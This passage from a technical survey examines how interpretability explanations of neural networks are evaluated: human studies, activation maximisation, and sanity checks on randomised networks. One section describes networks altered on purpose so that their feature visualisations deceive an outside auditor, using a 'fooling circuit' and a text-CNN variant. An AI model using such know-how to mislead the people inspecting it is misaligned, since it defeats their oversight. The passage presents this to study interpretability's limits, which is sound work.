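High scores on the second task show that readers can tell which class the evidence supports, but not that the evidence is faithful. A program could probably score very well by looking up the network's prediction and printing the three words in the text most typical of that class, without using anything else about the network.

Choosing the better network comes closer to a test of faithfulness, because the answer depends on how the two networks differ. Scores near zero are still hard to interpret, because the explanations may have been unfaithful, or faithful explanations of both networks may have looked equally reasonable. Participants were also influenced by things unrelated to how a network makes its predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that they preferred the network with more highlighted passages and marked down n-grams that ran across the end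 of a sentence.

The same distinction applies to judgements about units. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models saw sets of images generated for 100 latents, without knowing which method had made them. They described what each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's example inputs will look to people and checks the results in user studies. The computed measures often did better than the participants in these studies.

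Both measure how easily people see a common theme, which matters to anyone who has to use the explanations. But Bolukbasi and colleagues' work with random directions showed that a clear theme in the examples may be a poor guide to what the unit does with other inputs. Researchers can still test such judgements, for example by having people disable the text CNN filters that seem irrelevant to them and measuring whether the classifier improves.

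### Predicting which picture excites a unit

A judge's answer is evidence about faithfulness if it is scored against the network's own activations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) showed participants reference images that strongly or weakly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an image CNN, and asked which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

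Ten participants in the first experiment chose the right image 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images made to excite the unit. Without references they were close to chance, so they were learning something about the unit from the references. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. With only one strongly activating photograph as a reference, accuracy was 73%. Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised" that participants found the right image even when the references seemed to have no clear theme, so people may be able to predict which images activate a unit without being able to name what it responds to.

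According to the study, these figures are close to an upper limit because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this kind of task as a variant of AUC, which fails the extra-labels test. For example, a participant who mistakes a Monarch detector for an insect detector will still choose correctly whenever the other photograph shows a truck.

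Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine image networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers, who gave over 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and two newer designs were slightly harder.

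Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same references but choosing new photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, where participants were close to chance with synthetic references. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably remain so. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the top images were a separate group with its own cause. People therefore learn about only a small part of a unit's behaviour from its top images.

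The networks in this study are small by present standards, so it shows only that units did not become easier to interpret across the sizes it tested. *SemanticLens* later found large differences in clarity between common image networks, with transformers and smaller, less accurate CNNs usually scoring lower. The results are compatible because *SemanticLens* measures how clear the examples look, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could use them to predict the unit's response.

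### Sampling the whole range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used people only to supply the concept vector. Crowd workers saw a label and 15 pictures and ticked the pictures it applied to. They did not see the activations or judge whether the label was good. The score was the correlation between their answers and the unit's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set, estimated from a sample.

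Labelling every picture would have cost about $600 for each neuron-label pair. A small random sample is cheap but may contain no picture of a rare concept. The study therefore favours pictures that are likely to affect the correlation because they activate the neuron strongly and fit the label according to SigLIP, a cheap model. To compensate, the study multiplies each picture's contribution by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so a picture that is 20 times as likely to be drawn counts one twentieth as much. This method needed about 30 times fewer pictures for the same accuracy.

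Mistakes by the raters are a further problem. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong 13% of the time. If 1% of pictures show a concept, a single "yes" is then correct only 6% of the time, because false alarms on the other 99% swamp the true cases. Even when two raters independently say yes, the probability is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

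The study combines ratings with this formula, using either a fixed 1% or SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. With two raters and 90 pictures, the cost fell to $0.72 per pair.

The main experiment covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks and labels from five methods, or 1,000 pairs. Average correlations were low for all of them:

| Method | How it chooses a label | Correlation |
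|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits the neuron's whole range of activation | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches the neuron to words with an image-text model | 0.16 |
| MAIA | a language model runs its own experiments | 0.12 |
| INVERT | picks from the dataset's class labels | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model describes the top images | 0.12 |

A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The raters' errors explain part of the low correlation, but even when scores were computed with SigLIP alone, the best method reached only 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other. The two methods based on language models were no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the language-model methods focus on the strongest activations and produce labels of less consistent quality.

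The winner's lead is less certain than the averages suggest. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also helped to select the pictures and interpret the ratings. With the starting probability fixed at 1%, Linear Explanations led the next method by 0.02 on one network and 0.03 on the other, and each score had a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02.

These methods had to give each neuron a single concept. When Linear Explanations could combine concepts, it used about two per neuron on average, and its SigLIP score on the second network rose from 0.30 to 0.35. The single-concept limit therefore caused part of the poor fit, but most of it remained without the limit.

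## Inputs constructed to excite a unit

A list of a unit's top inputs can contain only inputs that were already collected. Researchers can avoid this limit by constructing an input that excites the unit as strongly as possible, a method called activation maximisation. If the result is a picture, it is called a feature visualisation. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and it is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the latents of an image network, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that stand for concepts such as "pool table" and "horse".

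### From an image to a text

An image is a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), the weights stay fixed and the search is for the image with the highest activation $f(x)$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how the activation would change with each pixel and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

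$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The steps lead to a local maximum, so a different starting image can give a different result.

Without further constraints, the constructed image is often a fine, noisy pattern like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. *SALVE* therefore penalises large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also shifts, scales and rotates the image at random between steps, so that a pattern can't depend on one exact position. The pictures become easier to recognise, but part of what a viewer recognises may come from the constraints rather than the unit.

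This method is hard to apply to text because words are discrete. Optimising a word vector can produce one that doesn't belong to any word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that the cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word averaged 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they replaced the optimised vectors with the nearest words, the resulting phrases excited the units less than phrases from existing text did.

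They then optimised a blend of words for each position, with softmax setting the shares. The best blend may still spread over many words, which no real text does. Their solution, the Gumbel-softmax trick, adds random noise $g_v$ to the logarithm of each word's share $p_v$, divides by a "temperature" $\tau$, and applies softmax again:

$$p'_v = \mathrm{softmax}_v\left[\frac{\log p_v + g_v}{\tau}\right]$$

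At a low temperature $\tau$, almost all the weight falls on one word, and the noise makes each word's chance of being chosen equal to its share. Gradually lowering $\tau$ lets the search start with blends of words and end with something close to actual words.

Poerner and colleagues tested this on Imaginet, a system with two recurrent networks that read image captions, one to predict the next word and the other to predict visual features of the scene. They trained it on 566,435 captions and optimised five-word phrases for 160 randomly chosen output units and for groups of hidden units. In all four comparisons, the constructed phrases excited their targets more than the best phrases from the captions (p < 0.001). The misspellings below come from Imaginet's dictionary.

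| Output unit | Best phrase in the captions | Constructed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| a visual feature | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.44) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.46) |
| next word is "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.28) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.54) |
| next word is "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.45) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.32) |

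Constructed phrases for the visual units rarely contained function words such as *a* and *and*, which suggests that these units ignore them. Phrases for the next-word units sometimes kept a grammatical ending such as "under an". The captions alone could suggest that both networks had learned grammar, because they contain few ungrammatical phrases to test this.

This is a good argument for constructed text, and better evidence than the activation scores. Poerner and colleagues assume that a representation is better if it excites the unit more, but the search maximises exactly that. A perfect search over all strings could never do worse than a search over the strings that occur, so the scores show that the optimiser works, not that its phrases describe the units better. Poerner and colleagues also point out that the constructed phrase for "race" covers both horses and motorbikes, while the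 caption phrase covers only horses. But they compare only one phrase of each kind, and the top ten caption phrases might have included motorbikes too.

### The best phrase for a text CNN filter

A filter in a one-layer text CNN needs no search. Its score is a dot product, so the gradient with respect to the n-gram's vector is the filter itself:

$$\frac{\partial \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{f} \rangle}{\partial \mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{f}$$

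Gradient ascent on $\mathbf{u}$ raises the score without limit, because the gradient is the same at every step. If we fix the length of $\mathbf{u}$ at $r$, the best vector is $r\mathbf{f}/\|\mathbf{f}\|$, which is the filter's weights rescaled. If we instead allow only blends of words, a blend's slot score is a weighted average of its words' slot scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best word. Choosing the best word for each slot therefore gives the highest score. The result is the best possible n-gram, which Jacovi and colleagues compared with the best natural one.

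Such n-grams combine words that never occur together, and they can suggest the wrong name for a filter. For one Elec filter, the best natural n-gram is "one little hitch" (5.72) and the best possible one is "path delight everyday" (9.54). Someone who saw only the second would probably not guess that the filter responds to complaints about small faults. For the filter whose best natural n-gram is "still working perfect", only four of the 21 top-scoring words (seven per slot) fill the same slot in any of its seven best natural n-grams. These are *works*, *holding*, *invaluable* and *perfect*. *England* scores 3.09 in the third slot, more than *great* at 2.65, presumably for the same reason that *crt* scores so highly in the first.

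Such n-grams still matter if someone can add text to the input. Max-pooling keeps only a filter's highest score, so one nonsense phrase can override every other match in a long review. Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether this would change a network's prediction. One filter has a limited effect, since raising the pooled score of the "still working perfect" filter from 6.42 to its maximum of 9.00 adds 2.58 times the filter's weight for each class to that class's total, and the other filters may outweigh that.

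If a nonsense trigger phrase changes the network's verdict through a particular filter, that is strong evidence that the network uses the filter's score. It also proves that the filter's label is incomplete, since no sensible label would cover the phrase. But the label may still be accurate for ordinary reviews, where the phrase never appears.

### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used the gap between natural and constructed inputs to build networks with misleading visualisations. Their first method is a "fooling circuit" of six units. Suppose $F$ responds to feathers and $D$ to donuts. They add a small classifier $E$ that gives 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the optimisation process, and wire up three more units:

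$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE) \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k) \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. With $k = 100$ and a photograph for which $F = 8$ and $D = 3$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ equals $F$, the feather unit. On a constructed image, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, the donut unit. Visualising $A$ therefore produces a donut, although $A$ responds to feathers in every photograph that $E$ classifies correctly.

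Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimisation. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then made every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) produce the visualisation of some other unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, they replaced $D$ with a filter whose weights were a copy of the Mona Lisa, and the visualisation showed a distorted Mona Lisa.

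The second method needs no classifier. Constructed images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change. The altered network also gave the same answer as the original on all 5,878 images in a dataset that shares no classes with ImageNet.

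The same trick would work in a text CNN. If we copied the "still working perfect" filter and added −7 to the copy's scores, the best n-gram in the data would score −0.58, which ReLU turns into zero, while "saves delight invaluable" would score 2.00. The copy would have no effect on any text in the data, whatever its class weights, so no test on those texts could reveal those weights.

These demonstrations show what is possible when someone alters the network on purpose. They matter most for an outside auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. They don't establish whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

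### Whether constructed and natural images take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer, where each unit's class is known. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by pairs of images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes.

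The visualisations' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. At scores near 0, a constructed cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as much as a photograph of an airplane does. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores, because photographs from two other collections, including the one that shares no classes with ImageNet, resembled others of their own class much more closely in all but the last few layers.

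The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports a somewhat weaker claim than their conclusion that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. A photograph of a cat also activates units for sofas, grass and lighting, and the correlation counts all of these, whether or not they affect the "cat" unit. A constructed image that contained only what is needed to activate the unit might therefore score low and still be a faithful explanation. A comparison restricted to the activations that contribute to the unit would be more convincing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also pass a misleading visualisation. If a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualisation passes. They also note that the results might differ for other networks.

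### How much a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn even from a perfect visualisation. Suppose you know the inputs at which a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest, and the two values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. You want to predict $f(x)$ for a new input. If you always guess the midpoint, your error is at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that no way of using the visualisation can guarantee anything better if all you know is that the unit belongs to a neural network. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the activation is 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. One unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. Another climbs to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. Both units have the same minimum and maximum at the ends of the range, but at 0.5 the first is at its minimum and the second at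 its maximum. Any prediction for that point is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them, and you can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The result holds for piecewise linear units and for units whose output only rises or only falls as an input increases. For convex functions, the error that can't be ruled out is half as large. Of the function classes examined, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input can always be fully recovered. The same reasoning applies to lists of the natural inputs that most excite a unit, because two units can have the same top ten and differ on all other inputs.

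A text CNN filter is a linear function of 100 or more numbers, and such functions may not be recoverable when the inputs are bounded. Geirhos and colleagues point out that they become recoverable without such bounds. This follows from the calculation for filters above, since the best vector of a fixed length is proportional to $\mathbf{f}$ and, together with its score, determines every other score. This is no longer true once the vector is converted into words. The phrase "saves delight invaluable" and its total of 9.00 give an upper limit for other phrases, but the scores of *not* and *works* can't be calculated from them.

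The theorem concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how often training produces such units. People in the earlier prediction experiments did better than chance with synthetic images, so many units must be easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer cannot know in advance which units these are. They also looked for a way to identify them, using 84 units whose predictability for people was already known. Units were somewhat easier to predict if the direction of optimisation changed less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the angle between steps). A second measure of how straight the optimisation path was showed no such correlation, and they call the evidence preliminary.

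### Keeping constructed inputs close to real ones

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to make constructed inputs more natural. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, work with real tokens throughout, so nothing needs converting back into words. They score a text $\mathbf{t}$ of $n$ tokens by the unit's activation minus a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

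$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i H_i$$

$H_i$ measures how unexpected token $i$ is given the tokens before it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily fluency is weighted. The method runs with eight values of $\lambda$ at once, so a reader can choose between fluent texts and strongly activating ones.

One neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Tests with constructed texts showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and, even more strongly, to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which a search of existing text failed to find. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs with different starting texts, so a single run can miss the pattern completely. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron responds to many unrelated things, which a search for the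 maximum will not find.

Fluent text can also lack a clear meaning. For another neuron, the best reasonably fluent text was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un". Thompson and colleagues found that using a larger model to judge fluency made the texts easier for people to understand. This makes an explanation more plausible, but some of the added meaning may come from the larger model rather than the neuron. *ContextBench* (2025) has since made the task a benchmark, in which a method must write fluent text that strongly activates each of 205 latents from sparse autoencoders.

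For images, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of real photographs instead of maximising the unit's activation. They record the spread of activations in several layers for reference photographs, taken either from the unit's class or from the image patches that excite it most, and then adjust the constructed image until its activations have a similar spread. Repeating a pattern all over the image no longer helps, because it would produce more high activations than a photograph does. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that the image for a beak detector needn't include the grass behind the bird.

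ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of *VITAL*'s images to the class they were meant to represent, compared with only 21% of images from a standard method. CLIP, a separate image-text model, recognised the class in 67% of *VITAL*'s images, 7% of the standard method's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, descriptions of *VITAL*'s images were also closer to the correct class.

These large improvements in recognisability make the images more plausible as explanations, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. An image built to resemble photographs of cows will look like a cow even if the network identifies cows partly by the grass. Weighting by contribution should reduce this problem if the estimates are right. *VITAL* would probably also do better on Geirhos and colleagues' check, but passing would be weaker evidence than for other methods, because *VITAL* optimises something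 close to the similarity in intermediate layers that the check measures.

### Causes that occur together

Making constructed inputs more natural also gives up some of their main advantage. Chris Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. If every cow in the data stands on grass, the photographs that excite a unit most will show cows on grass whether it responds to the cow or to the grass. A constructed image can leave one of them out. The argument is sound in principle, but Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2021 whether people gain this causal understanding. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the tests found no evidence that a widely used visualisation method did better than simple alternatives.

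Often the most informative constructed input is a natural one with a single change. For example, we can't tell from the Yelp reviews alone whether the filter that responds to "go wrong" needs the negation that usually comes before it. If we delete *can't* from a review, the score of "go wrong when" stays the same, so the negation isn't necessary.

The choice of input should therefore depend on the question. Learning what a filter does on Yelp reviews requires reviews from across the filter's whole range of scores, and learning which word in a phrase is responsible for its score requires altered versions of that phrase. Learning what an ill-intentioned user could make the filter do requires the strangest inputs a search can find, since that user isn't limited to natural text. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. For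 a filter, that would mean treating "path delight everyday" as a reason to look up how *delight* scores in real reviews, rather than as a name for what the filter detects.

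## The same methods applied to untrained networks

People usually take a convincing label for a unit as a sign that the network learned something. It is such a sign only if the same method would do worse on a network that had learned nothing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing label} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{convincing label} \mid \text{not learned})}$$

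Suppose the odds that a unit has learned a concept are even, and a method finds a convincing label for 90% of the units that have. If it also finds one for 30% of units with random weights, finding a label raises the odds to 3 to 1. If it finds one for 90% of units with random weights, the odds stay even. Na and colleagues' result that more than 90% of units are interpretable doesn't include the rate for units with random weights, which is needed for this comparison.

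A null model, here a network with random weights, provides a baseline. It can show whether a label depends on training, but not whether the label is accurate. A unit with random weights may respond only to the word *papers*, in which case the label "papers" describes its response correctly even though training had no part in it.

### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a prediction, on networks with randomised weights. They took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that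 classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

| Method | How it makes the map | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures how the class score changes with each pixel | changes |
| GradCAM | adds up the last convolutional layer's maps, weighted by their gradients | changes |
| Gradient × input | multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | looks similar, but signs change |
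| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | looks similar, but signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | drops negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU | no change |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM | no change |

Guided backpropagation produced the same map no matter how many of the weights were random. Such a map can't help anyone debug a network, because it would look the same if the network were broken.

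The two methods that multiply by the input are harder to judge. A viewer could still make out the bird in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the comparison kept the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. If a pixel's value is zero, its product with any gradient is zero, so a white digit on a black background, for example, reappears in the map whatever the network computes.

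In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks were fully trained, but they could only guess on new pictures because the labels had nothing to do with the images. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

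The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed rule that marks sharp changes of brightness without any network. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that has only one layer. It applies a filter of 3 × 3 weights $w_{kl}$ at every position, passes the scores through ReLU and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel at $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

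where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive score and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, $a$ has the same value at all nine positions, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Random weights therefore draw edges too.

A text CNN has a similar built-in pattern. Max-pooling passes on only one n-gram per filter, so the gradient of a positive pooled score is the filter's weights for the words in that n-gram and zero for every other word. A gradient map for one filter therefore always highlights one unbroken phrase, even when the weights are random. Highlighting a neat phrase isn't evidence that the filter has learned about phrases.

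### How much should an explanation change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this test can't rank explanation methods, though people have used it to do so. They replaced each map's 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. On this measure, over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranked the methods in nearly the reverse order.

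Part of the problem lies in the usual measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM. For each patch it includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two identical maps score 1, while two unrelated ones score 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that drew new random noise for every network would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which helps them on this test without making them more faithful.

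Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when a network is randomised from the top down, because the lower layers keep their weights at first. If these layers ignore some part of the input, no layer above them can respond to it. In a text CNN, randomising the last layer doesn't change any filter's scores, so each filter still passes on the same n-gram. A faithful list of pooled n-grams should therefore stay the same, although the classes they support should change.

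Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one filter has a pooled score of 10 and another has 2, and we draw their weights for a class from the same bell curve centred on zero. The second filter contributes more than the first, for or against the class, only if its weight is over five times as large in magnitude, which has about a 13% chance of happening. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for ReLU networks. Some image networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer near the end of ResNet-34, the explanations barely changed, as they should have, because the outputs still correlated with the original ones.

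They conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation depends on the weights, but that a bigger change in the explanation doesn't mean it is better. They also report two earlier criticisms. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some methods fail because of the choice of task, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

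This seems right about ranking, but it doesn't justify guided backpropagation. The argument about lower layers applies while some layers are intact, and guided backpropagation gave the same map even when none were. It may have done well with blurred regions because a method that outlines the main object in a picture will often find the pixels that matter, whether or not its output depends on the network.

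### Random filters over pre-trained word vectors

The following argument is not in any of these studies, but it needs only the formula for slot scores. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a filter's weights for one slot, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ the vectors of two words. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{g} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{w}', \mathbf{g} \rangle| = |\langle \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}', \mathbf{g} \rangle| \le \|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}'\| \, \|\mathbf{g}\|$$

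In any filter, trained or not, the slot scores of two words can differ by at most the distance between their vectors multiplied by the length of the slot's weight vector.

For random filters we can be more exact. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve around zero, the scores of two words correlate across filters, and the correlation equals the cosine similarity of their vectors:

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{g} \rangle, \langle \mathbf{w}', \mathbf{g} \rangle\right) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}' \rangle}{\|\mathbf{w}\| \, \|\mathbf{w}'\|}$$

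In a vocabulary of 20,000 words with vectors of equal length, the top word for a random slot will score about 4 standard deviations above zero. If that word is *excellent*, and *superb* has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, then *superb* scores 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Reaching the top ten takes a score of about 3.3, so *superb* has roughly a 44% chance, compared with 0.05% for an unrelated word. If *excellent* has five neighbours this close, about two of them will join it in the top ten, and someone reading the list could easily conclude that the filter detects praise.

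For n-grams, the correlation is the average of the cosine similarities between the words in each slot, again assuming vectors of equal length. If *was* and *is* have a similarity of 0.7, "was so good" and "is so good" have a correlation of (0.7 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.9. If the word vectors were random too, and *was* and *is* had a similarity of 0, the correlation would still be 0.67 because the phrases share two of their three words. So the same words would still tend to recur in the top list of a random filter over random vectors.

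A random filter will seldom separate words whose vectors are close together. For example, it would often list *bad* next to *good* when applied to the vectors Kim started from. The trained Elec filter scores "'m really pleased" far above "'m really upset". If the vectors for *pleased* and *upset* were close together before training, that gap is much better evidence of learning than the theme shared by the filter's top phrases.

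Even if a trained filter tells praise from criticism, the filter itself may not have learned the distinction. Jacovi and colleagues also let training adjust the word vectors, so the vectors for *pleased* and *upset* may already have moved apart before they reach the filter. A random filter applied to the adjusted vectors might then tell praise from criticism too.

Neither Jacovi and colleagues nor Na and colleagues compared trained filters with untrained ones, though this would not be difficult. Researchers could keep the word vectors, replace each filter with a random one of the same length, retrain the last layer and list each filter's top phrases. Judges would then look for themes without knowing which lists came from trained filters. Bolukbasi and colleagues came close to this when they tested random directions in BERT, because their sentence vectors came from a trained network, just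 as a random filter's inputs come from trained word vectors.

Random filters can also help a classifier somewhat, as Marzban and Crick showed with a network whose first layer was random and frozen. Even a filter that contributes to correct classifications may therefore have learned nothing, because the later layers can learn to use whatever it responds to.

### Text classifiers with an untrained part

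*No Training Required* (2019) explores using random text encoders to classify sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, cites studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied Adebayo and colleagues' test to text. They used four pre-trained transformers, including BERT, on four tasks. Three tasks were to classify sentiment in financial headlines, film-review sentences and full film reviews, and the fourth was to classify professions in short biographies. To make an untrained classifier, they randomised the layers that turn the transformer's output into a class but kept the transformer's trained weights.

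They measured each method's infidelity, the share of words that must be removed, starting with those the method ranks as most important, before the classifier's prediction changes. For the trained BERT on film-review sentences, infidelity was 61% when words were removed in random order and 22% with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from versions of the text with words missing. With the untrained classifier, every method still did better than random order, and SHAP required removing only about half as many words.

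Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is if people treat low infidelity as a sign that the classifier has learned something sensible. But an untrained classifier also computes its prediction from the words, and SHAP found words on which that prediction depended, so its explanation was reasonably faithful to a network that hadn't learned the task. Because low infidelity doesn't show that a classifier has learned its task, Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing any fidelity score with its value on an untrained model.

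Their other result is more damaging to the gradient methods. They took the 25% of words that a method rated most important for each of two classifiers, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. The table shows the average percentages across all 16 pairs of transformer and task. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
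|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

The two trained classifiers differed only in the random starting weights of their top layers, and they agreed on the vast majority of texts. Yet the gradient method's explanations for one trained classifier were as similar to those for an untrained classifier as to those for the other trained classifier.

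We should expect some overlap, because the underlying transformer was always the same and Binder and colleagues' argument applies. But the overlap for SHAP fell from 65% to 29%, which suggests that the important words did change and that the gradient methods did not detect this. One reason may be that Zafar and colleagues reduced each word's gradient to its length, which discards the sign, and signs also distinguished the trained image network from the random one.

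Other methods can pass the same test. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) ranks words by scaled attention. The rankings from four trained classifiers overlapped with one another by 41% to 56%, but with those from an untrained classifier by only 12% to 28%. The four were trained with a method meant to make explanations more stable, but ordinary training also produced more overlap among trained classifiers (33% to 44%) than with an untrained one (16% to 27%).

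### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In all these text experiments the transformer kept its training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and randomised whole language models. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

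- the trained model
- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
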